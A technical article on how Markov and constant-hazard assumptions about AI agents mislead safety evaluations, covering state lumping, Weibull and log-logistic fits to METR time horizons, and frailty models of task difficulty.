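# When memoryless, time-homogeneous models of AI behavior mislead safety evaluations

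## What it means to assume memoryless and unchanging behavior

Safety evaluations of AI systems mostly consist of short, separate runs. A run is one execution of a system on a task, such as a chatbot answering a question or an agent (a language model that calls software tools in a loop) repairing a bug. Evaluators count the runs that went wrong and use the count to predict behavior in deployment, where a system may operate for weeks, keep notes from one day to the next and take many thousands of actions. This prediction requires a model of how behavior unfolds over time. The simplest models are memoryless, meaning that the next step depends only on the present situation, and time-homogeneous, meaning that the same probabilities hold at every step. They are appealing largely because they need little data and yield simple formulas.

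Suppose an evaluator has watched 1,000 short runs and seen no harmful act. If every run carries the same chance $p$ of harm, independently of the others, a clean record has probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.3%. So the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most 3 in 1,000. This is a modest claim, since at that rate another 1,000 runs would bring at least one harmful act with probability 95%. To carry even this much over to months of continuous use, the evaluator has to assume that:

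- the tasks in use resemble the test tasks, in kind and in frequency;
- the outcome of one task has no bearing on the next;
- within a long run, the chance of harm at the next step depends on the present situation, and the evaluator's description of that situation omits nothing from earlier that matters;
- this chance is the same at step 10,000 as at step 10;
- the system spends its time in the same mix of situations in use as in the tests;
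- one deployment lasting months goes through what the 1,000 runs went through side by side.

The resemblance of tasks is an ordinary sampling problem. The rest concerns time, and probability theory has names for most of it.

### Terms

A state is the summary of a run's situation that a model uses to predict what comes next, for instance "working" or "waiting for a tool". Write $X_t$ for the state at step $t$. A process is *Markov* if

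$$P(X_{t+1}=x \mid X_t, X_{t-1},\dots,X_1) = P(X_{t+1}=x \mid X_t).$$

In a board game played with dice, the probability of landing on a given square next depends only on the present square, not on the route taken to reach it, so the process is Markov. It is also *time-homogeneous* if that probability is the same on every turn, as it is when the dice do not wear. A process can have one property without the other. In an exercise in *Finite Markov Chains* (Kemeny and Snell, 1976), a player tosses a fair coin after heads and, after tails, a coin whose chance of heads on toss $n$ is $1/n$. The process is Markov because only the last result matters, but it is not time-homogeneous because the second coin's chance of heads changes from toss to toss.

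A process is *stationary* if its statistical properties stay the same when the observation window moves in time: any hour of a stationary server log looks, statistically, like any other hour. It is *ergodic* if the long-run average along one trajectory equals the average across many parallel ones. One fair die thrown 10,000 times shows about as many sixes as 10,000 fair dice thrown once. (Kemeny and Snell also call a set of states "ergodic" if the process can move among all of them and never leaves, which is a different notion.)

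The *hazard* is the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far. If 500 runs are still clean after 50 steps and 5 of them fail at step 51, the estimated hazard at that step is 1%. The half-life model of agent success assumes that the hazard is constant. An *absorbing state* is one that a process never leaves, such as having deleted a database that has no backup.

A process with fixed transition probabilities is not necessarily stationary, because the chance of being in each state can still change over time. Suppose an agent is either on task or stuck. At each step, an on-task agent gets stuck with probability 0.02 and a stuck agent recovers with probability 0.08. In the long run, the agent spends 0.02/(0.02 + 0.08) = 20% of its steps stuck. But if every run starts on task, the chance of being stuck after $n$ steps is $0.2(1-0.9^n)$, which is 2% after one step, 13% after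 ten and close to 20% only after about fifty. The average over a ten-step test is 8%. If harm happens only while the agent is stuck, the test understates the long-run rate by a factor of 2.4, even though the transition probabilities never change. If the runs started with the agent stuck, the test would overstate the rate.

A stationary process also need not be ergodic. Li (2026), in *Poincaré Meets Bellman*, points to stationary mixtures with a persistent hidden component. Suppose that 1 deployment in 100 starts with a wrong instruction in its configuration file and fails on 10% of days, while the others never fail. The failure rate across all deployments is constant at 0.1% per day, but each deployment's own rate stays at either 10% or zero. An evaluator who assumes that every deployment has a daily failure rate of 0.1% would expect 9.5% of them to fail at least once in 100 days. Only 1%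 do, and those fail about ten times each.

Li keeps both of these apart from path dependence, in which earlier actions affect what can happen later. In the configuration example, past failures help predict future ones, but no failure causes another, because the fault was there from the start. If all deployments instead start alike, but one agent writes a wrong conclusion into its memory on day 3 and acts on it from then on, its later failures come from that note, which a state such as "working" leaves out. The two failure logs can look much the same, but the remedies differ, because an inspection before launch catches the faulty configuration but not the note written on day 3. Under nonstationarity, the law governing the behavior itself changes with time. For example, when a vendor replaces the model in week six, every deployment changes, whatever its history. Li also warns that "nonergodic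 agent" has no literal meaning until someone specifies a stationary model for the agent. This matters because adaptive agents often generate nonstationary processes.

### The choice of state

Whether a language model is Markov depends on how the state is defined. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) takes the whole context as the state. A language model with fixed weights reads at most $K$ tokens (word fragments), where $K$ is the size of its context window, and outputs a probability for each of $T$ possible next tokens. Appending the chosen token gives the next state, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The next state depends only on the present one, because the model receives no other input. Generation is therefore Markov by construction, and it is time-homogeneous as long as the weights and sampling settings stay the same.

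Zekri and colleagues also prove that this chain has a unique stationary distribution, which does not depend on the prompt. But the chain can take far too long to reach this distribution for it to support long-run extrapolation. They trained a toy model on 0s and 1s with a window of three tokens, so the chain has only 14 states. Sampling temperature sets how random the choice of token is. The chain converged in 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and in 300 steps at a temperature of 1, but at 0.2 it had not converged after a million steps. Their bound on the speed of convergence also weakens as the window grows.

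An agent's context contains only part of its situation. Files, databases and other people's actions lie outside it, and information about them enters through tool calls. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) therefore treats agents as partially observed processes. The true state is hidden, and a probability distribution over possible states could take its place, but this distribution is often too large to model.

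Evaluators work with far coarser states than any of these. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to agent logs, sorts steps under labels such as "plan", "tool call", "retry" and "wait". Each label covers a huge number of contexts. Whether the sequence of labels is Markov is an empirical question, because it may not be even when the underlying process is.

### How merging states makes the past matter

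Suppose an agent works from either a sound plan or a flawed one. Now and then it runs into a tool error, after which it draws up a new plan that is as likely to be flawed as sound. The transition probabilities are:

| From | To sound plan | To flawed plan | To tool error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Flawed plan | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Tool error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

This is a time-homogeneous Markov chain. The evaluator's log, however, has one label, "working", for both kinds of plan. At the first "working" label after an error the two plans are equally likely, so the chance that a tool error comes next is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. A second "working" label in a row is evidence for a sound plan, whose probability is now 0.6, and the chance of an error falls to 0.22. After $n$ such labels it is

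$$h(n)=\frac{0.1\cdot 0.9^{\,n-1}+0.4\cdot 0.6^{\,n-1}}{0.9^{\,n-1}+0.6^{\,n-1}},$$

which gives 0.15 for $n=5$, 0.108 for $n=10$ and approaches 0.1. The present label is "working" in every case, and the forecast still depends on the labels before it.

Adding recent labels to the state does not fully fix this. If the evaluator keeps the last $k$ labels, $k$ "working" labels in a row may be the whole streak or the end of a longer one, and the chance of an error differs between the two. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (Geiger and Temmel, 2012) gives an example with the same cause, in which merging two states with different chances of staying put produces a process that is not Markov of any finite order.

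An evaluator who fits a two-state chain anyway gets a single error probability for all "working" steps, which is 0.16 with enough data. This estimate is too low just after an error and too high late in a streak. Under the fitted chain, a new streak has a 3% chance of lasting another 20 steps, but the true chance is 6%.

Here the merged model was too pessimistic. With a different chain, it can be too optimistic, which is the dangerous error. In this chain, every run starts with a sound plan, which goes wrong with probability 0.02 at each step. A flawed plan never recovers and leads to visible failure with probability 0.05 at each step, and failure is absorbing. About 96% of runs get through the first ten steps. From this, an evaluator who assumes a constant hazard would predict that 68% get through a hundred, but only 22% do. Although the chain's transition probabilities are constant, merging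 sound and flawed plans into one "working" state produces a hazard that changes with time. It starts at zero and climbs toward 2%, because a growing share of the surviving runs has a flaw that has not yet surfaced.

Agent logs contain such pairs of states. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites 1,794 annotated coding-agent trajectories in which the first error typically occurred early and its symptoms appeared much later. Between the two, a coarse log would show only that the agent was working. The annotations concern coding errors, not harm, but the effect requires only a delay between a cause and its visible result.

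Kemeny and Snell found the condition under which merging is safe and named it *lumpability*. As Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, restate it, for every pair of groups $A$ and $B$ the total probability of moving into $B$,

$$\sum_{y\in B} p(y \mid x),$$

must be the same for every state $x$ in $A$. The sound and flawed plans violate it, with 0.1 against 0.4. Kemeny and Snell also have a weather chain for the Land of Oz in which each day is nice, rainy or snowy. There, merging rain and snow into "not nice" leaves a Markov chain, because a nice day is equally likely to follow either.

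Few merges meet this condition exactly. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging typically destroys the Markov property. Geiger and Temmel, crediting Gurvits and Ledoux, add that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense" among all chains, so that an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can break the equality. The practical question is how far a merge falls short. Atay and colleagues derive a bound. With $Y$ for the label, $X$ for the underlying state and $I$ for mutual information (the amount by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another),

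$$I(Y_{t+1};\,Y_{\text{past}} \mid Y_t)\;\le\; I(Y_{t+1};\,X_t \mid Y_t).$$

Past labels improve the forecast of the next label by no more than the true underlying state would. An evaluator could therefore have people mark a sample of "working" steps as sound or flawed. If the marks barely improve the forecast, combining sound and flawed steps under one label does little harm.

Atay and colleagues point out that the same chain can be Markov under one grouping of its states but not under another. Labels that work for forecasting task success may therefore fail for forecasting harm. *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* (2026) distinguishes strong lumpings from weak ones, which may keep the Markov property only for some starting distributions. Labels that pass in tests with fresh sessions could therefore fail in deployments that resume from saved memory. Li describes two situations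 that have the same outcome if an agent waits but different outcomes if it acts. If the agent only waited during testing, the tests don't justify merging the two situations.

### Enlarging the state, and what it costs

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, regard non-Markov behavior as "merely a sign that the state space ought to be enlarged". Research in their own field, animal behavior, supports this view. Early Markov models, whose state was just the current movement, fitted poorly. Models that add hidden states (hunger would be one) now describe worms, larval zebrafish and mice accurately, and the mouse model that Vastola and Rajan analyze has only five such states. Kemeny and Snell make the same point with an exercise about a process that moves among five positions and always waits two extra steps at one of them. The process is not Markov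 if its state is only its position, but it becomes Markov with a few more states to record how long it has waited.

Enlarging the state doesn't always require keeping a longer record of past steps. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) contrasts a coding agent's history of proposed edits with a snapshot of the current codebase and its logs. The snapshot may contain everything about the earlier edits that matters for the next one.

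This view is mathematically correct, since any process is Markov if the state is its entire history. For the same reason, the claim that behavior is Markov in *some* state rules nothing out. An evaluator needs a state that is both sufficient and small enough to estimate, and the data requirements grow quickly as the state includes more history. With six labels and two ways for a run to end, success and failure, each row of the transition table has seven free probabilities, for a total of 42. There are 252 if the state is the last two labels, 1,512 if it is the last three and 54,432 if it is the last five. If the 1,000 test runs had 20 steps each, they would supply on average about 3,300 observations per row for the one-label chain and fewer than three for the five-label one. With the whole context as the state, Zekri and colleagues count about $10^{9632}$ nonzero transition probabilities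 for GPT-3, compared with $5\times10^{11}$ tokens of training text.

Hidden states need fewer parameters, but the evaluator has to infer them from outcomes. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) inferred them from sessions of benchmark questions, measuring correct answers rather than harm. They consider independence reasonable when each task gets a fresh session and doubtful when context accumulates. For one model's reasoning session, they chose three hidden states because a fourth improved predictions only slightly and multiplied the computation by 1.78. To save parameters, they still assumed that transition probabilities stay constant through the session. They note that context drift, adaptation, or a dependence on the number of past failures would make this assumption wrong.

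Recent history is sometimes not enough to define the state. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) placed the characters of a balanced bracket string at random positions among meaningless tokens, so no window of recent tokens, however long, summarizes the bracket history. A similar problem arises when an agent grants itself a temporary permission that it must later revoke, because the grant may lie any number of steps back. A list of open permissions would serve as the state, but someone must first recognize that the model needs it.

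Enlarging the state weakens the evidence most when harm is rare. Suppose the evaluator with 1,000 clean runs suspects that harm is possible only under a condition present in 1 run in 100, and adds that condition to the state. Only about ten of the runs now provide evidence about the dangerous state, and ten clean runs exclude, at 95% confidence, only harm rates above 26% in that state.

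## Constant failure rates and the half-life of an AI agent

The simplest description of an agent at work has one state, "has not failed yet". If the agent is Markov and time-homogeneous in that state, its hazard is constant and a single number, its half-life, describes it completely, as with a radioactive isotope. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model in May 2025 to explain measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, but gave it up in February 2026. METR measured success at tasks, mostly in software engineering, rather than harm.

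### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with a suite of 170 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes the enlarged suite of 228 tasks, in which a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR times software engineers on each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid attempts, it used an expert's figure instead.

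Each agent typically gets six to eight runs at each task. METR then fits the curve

$$P(\text{success}\mid t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of $t$ this is a logistic curve, so as a function of $t$ itself it is *log-logistic*. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any other success probability $p$ as

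$$T_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, not how long it can keep going. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. It also counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. So an agent that spends a month on small, separate requests is not attempting a month-long task, and its 50% horizon does not directly estimate how long it will run without trouble.

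Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A year later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate, which is wide because the suite had few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest measurements, published in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

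The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. The growth rate can be enough for a forecast of progress, but a safety argument usually needs the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks may matter more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

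### The constant-hazard model

An agent that can do an eight-hour task may fail at a sixteen-hour one, even though the longer task looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, attributes this to the agent having to succeed twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing each half, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

To make this exact, let $S(t)$ be the probability that the agent has not failed after $t$ minutes of a task, where a minute means the amount of work that a human does in a minute. With a constant hazard $\lambda$, a fraction $\lambda\,dt$ of the surviving runs fails in each short interval $dt$. Hence $dS/dt=-\lambda S$, and since every run starts out unfailed,

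$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t},\qquad T_p=\frac{-\ln p}{\lambda},\qquad \frac{T_p}{T_q}=\frac{\ln p}{\ln q}.$$

The 50% horizon is the half-life, $\ln 2/\lambda$. The 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$ times as long for every agent. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

The exponential is the only continuous survival curve without memory. Under this model, an agent that has worked through six hours of an eight-hour task has the same chance of finishing as a fresh agent has on a two-hour task. Ord also notes that dividing the work doesn't change the predicted risk, so one 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed. METR tries to select tasks that can't be divided this way, such as debugging jobs in which each fix reveals new problems. The model can still fit the success rates on these tasks, but METR didn't build the suite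 to make the model true.

The same model has a version in steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, an agent gets through $t$ steps with probability $p^t$, and the number of steps at which its success rate has dropped to $s$ is

$$\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent with 99% step accuracy has a 50% horizon of 69 steps. At 99.9% it has 693, so a tenfold cut in errors buys a tenfold longer task. This rests on two assumptions:

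- Step accuracy is constant. Step 500 is as safe as step 5, whatever happened in between.
- The agent never corrects itself. One bad step ruins the task.

The formula can still hold when an agent corrects some of its own errors. If the agent with 99% accuracy immediately repairs nine in ten of its errors, its rate of fatal errors is 0.1%, and the formula works with $p=0.999$. It fails when the chance of an error or of a repair changes during the task, as it would if mistakes already in the context made further mistakes more likely.

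Ord called the evidence for the model "merely suggestive". Ord drew exponential curves over METR's success rates for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's log-logistic curves, with one free parameter instead of two. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the measured horizon was 15 minutes, a difference well within the noise. Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with a constant hazard. A half-life of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, based on figures in METR's research note.

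The constant-hazard model fitted people worse than AI agents from the start. In METR's data, humans succeeded at about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours and at more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard implies a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the value for six hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or that the curve may average over people of different ability.

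### A hazard that declines with task length

The next simplest curve in survival analysis is the Weibull, which has a second parameter, $k$, for its shape:

$$S(t)=e^{-(\lambda t)^k},\qquad \text{hazard}=k\lambda^k t^{k-1},\qquad T_p=\frac{(-\ln p)^{1/k}}{\lambda}.$$

With $k=1$ this is the exponential. With $k>1$ the hazard rises with time, as it does for an aging machine, and with $k<1$ it falls. At $k=0.6$ the hazard 100 minutes into a task is 60% lower than at 10 minutes.

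Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and found $k$ significantly below 1 for every AI model. This result persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to abandon the constant hazard. A better fit alone would not have been enough, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the special case it contains.

The agents' values of $k$ cluster around 0.6 and have changed little as models improved. Nearly all the progress has come from changes in the scale parameter $\lambda$, which lower the hazard by the same factor at all task lengths. For humans, $k$ is about 0.37. This value fits the human curve well, since it implies a 22% success rate at eight times the 50% horizon. Ord observes that a low $k$ is neither good nor bad in itself. With the same 50% horizon, humans would do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on very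 short ones.

When the hazard is constant, lowering it by some factor at all times lengthens every horizon by the same factor, but this does not hold in general. In Forethought's edition of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord mistakenly adds that it holds whatever the shape of the curve. Under a Weibull with $k=0.6$, halving the hazard at every moment multiplies all horizons by $2^{1/0.6}$, or about 3.2, and horizons double when the hazard falls by only about a third. In that case, an evaluator who sees horizons double and concludes that the hazard has halved would overestimate the gain in safety.

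Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord because its 50% horizon, about five hours, was very long for a model of its time, but its 80% horizon was unremarkable. A low, human-like $k$ would explain this, because it flattens the curve. But the estimate of $k$ for Opus 4.5 was similar to that of other agents, while its $\lambda$ was similar to the human value. Ord suspected noise, since there is little data for any individual model.

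A few odd failures can distort such curves. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the log-logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter. METR tested the effect on the successor model, Opus 4.6, by counting all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

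Over some ranges of task length, neither an exponential nor a Weibull describes the data. Nguyen and Fithian let the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take any shape in which longer tasks are never easier on average. They found that the difficulty of METR's tasks hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, whereas a constant hazard would cut the success rate of an agent with a 10-minute half-life from 87% to 12.5% over that range. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The flat stretch mainly affects estimates for older agents, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. But it means that the risk added by each minute of human work varies with task length, and nobody knows whether similar stretches exist among tasks that last weeks.

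### What the curves imply for high reliability

All three curves pass through the 50% horizon and diverge on either side. The table gives the task lengths at which an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours reaches higher success rates. The log-logistic figures use a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length ($\beta=0.87$ in the formula above), which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports as the average on the original suite.

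| Required success | Constant hazard | Weibull, $k=0.6$ | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 2 h 1 min |
| 90% | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 47 min |
| 99% | 8.7 min | 31 s | 3.0 min |
| 99.9% | 52 s | 0.7 s | 12 s |

Replacing the constant hazard with the Weibull shortens the 99% horizon by a factor of 17. The constant hazard gives 600 minutes × $\ln 0.99/\ln 0.5$, or 8.7 minutes. The Weibull raises the ratio of logarithms, 0.0145, to the power $1/0.6$ before multiplying, which gives about 0.5 minutes. Because $k$ appears in the exponent, the result is very sensitive to it, and $k = 0.9$ would give a horizon of 5.4 minutes.

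Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at one twentieth of the log-logistic's, while in the table it is about one sixth. The two ratios differ because a steeper log-logistic curve has a longer 99% horizon. Either way, the two curves give very different horizons, and the data do not establish which is right. Hamilton found that the log-logistic fitted slightly better, while Ord leans slightly toward the Weibull as more plausible a priori. METR later compared the alternatives by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. A log-logistic with one slope for all agents did best, and the Weibull did about as well as METR's standard curve.

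Running the same tasks more times would not settle the matter. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it reports no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and because the result would be sensitive to broken tasks. If 1 task in 100 has a faulty scoring program that rejects every answer, a perfect agent appears to be 99% reliable. The curve may also level off below 100%. In one variant, METR multiplied all predicted success rates by 0.995 because research suggests that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. Under that curve, no task is short enough for 99.9% success, so the last row of the table would be empty.

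Safety claims depend on this part of the curve because tolerable rates of harm are small. Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours handles 1,000 access requests, each of which would take a person one minute, and every error grants access to someone who should have been refused. The expected number of errors is 1.2 under the constant hazard, 4 under the log-logistic and 15 under the Weibull. An evaluator who knew only the 50% horizon could not tell which of these estimates was right.

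The direction of the error depends on which task length the evaluator measured. Suppose the Weibull with $k=0.6$ is correct. An evaluator who measures the 50% horizon and assumes a constant hazard underestimates the failure rate on short tasks, by a factor of about 13 in the example. An evaluator who instead measures the 1.5% failure rate on one-minute tasks and extrapolates to longer ones gets a half-life of 46 minutes, when the true 50% horizon is 10 hours. For reliability, this second estimate is cautious because it understates the agent's success on longer tasks.

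Underestimating an agent's chance of success is dangerous when the task is harmful. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours on network intrusions, its probability of completing a 100-hour intrusion into a company's network is 0.1% under a constant hazard, 6% under the Weibull and 12% under the log-logistic. An evaluator might dismiss the first figure as negligible but not the other two, especially if an attacker can try many times.

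The shape of the hazard also affects forecasts. Assuming a constant hazard and a seven-month doubling time, Ord estimated that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be 22 months with a constant hazard and 37 months under the Weibull model. Both figures assume that horizons at all success rates grow at the same pace. METR expects this to hold at high reliability but has measured it only at 50% and 80%.

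None of these fits used data on harm. Most failed coding tasks hurt nobody, and an agent can do damage while completing its task, so a $k$ of 0.6 for task success does not estimate $k$ for harmful acts. But extrapolating a rate of harm from one task length to another still depends on the assumed shape in the same way, and the data that might reveal that shape are much scarcer for harm.

### Whether the hazard falls during a task

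Ord interprets a $k$ below 1 as a hazard that declines while the agent works. If this is right, an evaluator could trust an agent more in the second hour of a task once it has got through the first, and could concentrate on the early part of each run. But the fits don't measure this decline, because METR's analysis uses only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. The curve connects success rates on different tasks, some of which take people a minute and others a day.

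A declining curve could also arise if every task had its own constant hazard and some tasks were harder per minute than others, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote. The agreement among agents does not exclude this possibility, because they all attempted the same suite and a peculiarity of its tasks would push every estimate of $k$ in the same direction. Testing the claim requires records of when runs fail within tasks of the same length and difficulty, to see whether failures become rarer among the runs still going.

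## What success curves over task length cannot reveal

A success curve can flatten at long task lengths even if no agent becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose that a suite has hard and easy tasks in equal numbers at every length. Measuring time in hours of human work, an agent has a constant hazard of 2 per hour on hard tasks and 0.2 per hour on easy ones. Its success rates on one-hour and two-hour tasks are

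$$\frac{e^{-2}+e^{-0.2}}{2}=47.7\%,\qquad \frac{e^{-4}+e^{-0.4}}{2}=34.4\%.$$

If every task had the same constant hazard, set to match the one-hour success rate, the success rate at two hours would be 22.8%. A Weibull curve through the actual one-hour and two-hour rates has $k=0.53$, close to the 0.6 that Gus Hamilton found for AI agents. Ord took Hamilton's fits to mean that the hazard declines as a task goes on, but in this suite the hazard is constant throughout each task.

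The average hazard falls because runs on hard tasks drop out faster. Half of all runs start on hard tasks, but these make up only 14% of the runs still clean after one hour and 3% after two. The average hazard among clean runs drops from 1.1 per hour at the start to 0.46 after one hour and 0.25 after two. Statisticians call an unobserved multiplier on the hazard *frailty*. Here it is the task's difficulty, which is the same in every run of that task.

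For some decisions, the reason for the fall doesn't matter. An evaluator who wants the success rate on new two-hour tasks from the same suite can use 34.4% either way. A supervisor who doesn't know whether a task is hard or easy can also take some comfort from a clean first hour, which suggests that the task is easy. But that reassurance doesn't carry over to a new task, which is as likely to be hard as the last one was at the start. And if the agent repeats one hard task every day, the second hour is always as risky as the first. If the example's hazards were for harmful acts, a customer with only hard tasks would see harm in 98% of two-hour runs, rather than the suite average of 66%.

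### Why a curve gives only a lower bound

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out what a success curve can establish when tasks differ in this way. In the frailty model, a run of task $i$, which takes a person $t_i$ minutes, succeeds with probability

$$p_i=e^{-Z_i\,(t_i/s)^k}.$$

Here $Z_i$ is the task's frailty, $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ is the shape of the hazard *within* a task. The hazard rises during the task if $k>1$ and falls if $k<1$. The frailties can have any distribution, as long as it is the same at every task length. The success curve $S(t)$ is the average of $p_i$ over tasks of length $t$. It would be a Weibull with shape $k$ if all tasks had the same frailty, but variation in frailty makes it flatter.

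METR's log-logistic curve, $1/(1+(t/h)^\beta)$, can come from this model if and only if $k\ge\beta$. The bound follows from very short tasks, where the curve's failure rate is close to $(t/h)^\beta$. In the frailty model, the failure rate shrinks no faster than $t^k$ as tasks get shorter, because some tasks have a positive frailty and each of those fails at a rate proportional to $t^k$. If $\beta$ were larger than $k$, the curve would have fewer failures on very short tasks than any mixture of frailties could produce.

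The curve sets no upper bound on $k$, because a wider spread of difficulty can always offset a steeper hazard within tasks. For every $k$ above $\beta$, Zhao gives a distribution of frailties that reproduces the curve exactly. These distributions have infinite means, so the suite must contain some tasks that the agent fails almost at once, however short they are. METR's agents do occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, so this is less contrived than it may sound.

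The same argument applies to Weibull fits. Hamilton's shapes of 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans are only lower bounds on $k$ for each group. More data of the same kind would not help, since even a perfectly measured curve is consistent with every larger $k$.

For a log-logistic curve, a constant hazard on every task is possible if and only if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is the same condition as $\beta\le 1$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 80% and 50% horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, is almost exactly at the boundary. Claude Opus 4.6, with horizons of about 70 minutes and 12 hours, easily meets the condition. Its curve is far too flat for all tasks to share one half-life, but a different half-life for each task would explain it, and so would hazards that rise during every task.

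### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent several times on the same task, and the agreement between those runs carries information that the curve lacks. If two runs of a task are independent given its difficulty, both succeed with probability

$$p_i^2=e^{-2Z_i(t_i/s)^k}=e^{-Z_i\,(2^{1/k}t_i/s)^k}.$$

This is the probability that a single run would succeed on a task with the same frailty but $2^{1/k}$ times as long. Averaging over tasks gives $S(2^{1/k}t)$. If the horizontal axis counts doublings of task length, the two-run curve is the single-run curve shifted left by $1/k$.

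In the opening example $k=1$, so the shift is one doubling of task length. Two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed with probability $(e^{-4}+e^{-0.4})/2=34.4\%$, which is also the single-run success rate at two hours. If the hazard rose with $k=2$, the two-run rate at one hour would match the single-run rate at 1.4 hours, and with $k=0.6$ it would match the rate at 3.2 hours.

Zhao illustrates this with three models that have the same single-run curve, with $\beta=0.8$. They differ in how often two runs of the same task both succeed, here calculated at the 50% horizon:

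| Hazard within a task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling ($k=0.8$) | 50% | 33% |
| Constant ($k=1$) | 50% | 36% |
| Rising ($k=2$) | 50% | 43% |

The differences are small, so estimating $k$ takes many tasks. If the hazard within tasks is steeper, difficulty must vary more across tasks to flatten the curve to the same shape, so runs of the same task agree more often.

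Success curves can give evidence about the direction of the hazard without assuming a Weibull form. Zhao proves that if the average hazard within tasks never increases, the two-run curve lies at least one doubling away from the single-run curve at every length. A smaller shift is therefore evidence against a constant or falling hazard, though the hazard could still fall over part of a task. A shift of more than one doubling at some lengths doesn't show that the hazard falls throughout.

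More generally, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives an inequality for the probability that $r$ runs of the same task all succeed, which benchmarks call pass^k, with k for the number of runs:

$$E[p^r]\ \ge\ (E[p])^r.$$

For $r\ge 2$, the two sides are equal only if $p$ is the same for every task. With two runs, the gap is the variance of $p$, which in the example is 34.4% − 22.8%, or 11.7 points when calculated from unrounded values. The relative gap grows quickly with the number of runs. The probability that ten runs of the same one-hour task all succeed is 6.8%, but an evaluator who raised 47.7% to the tenth power would predict 0.06%.

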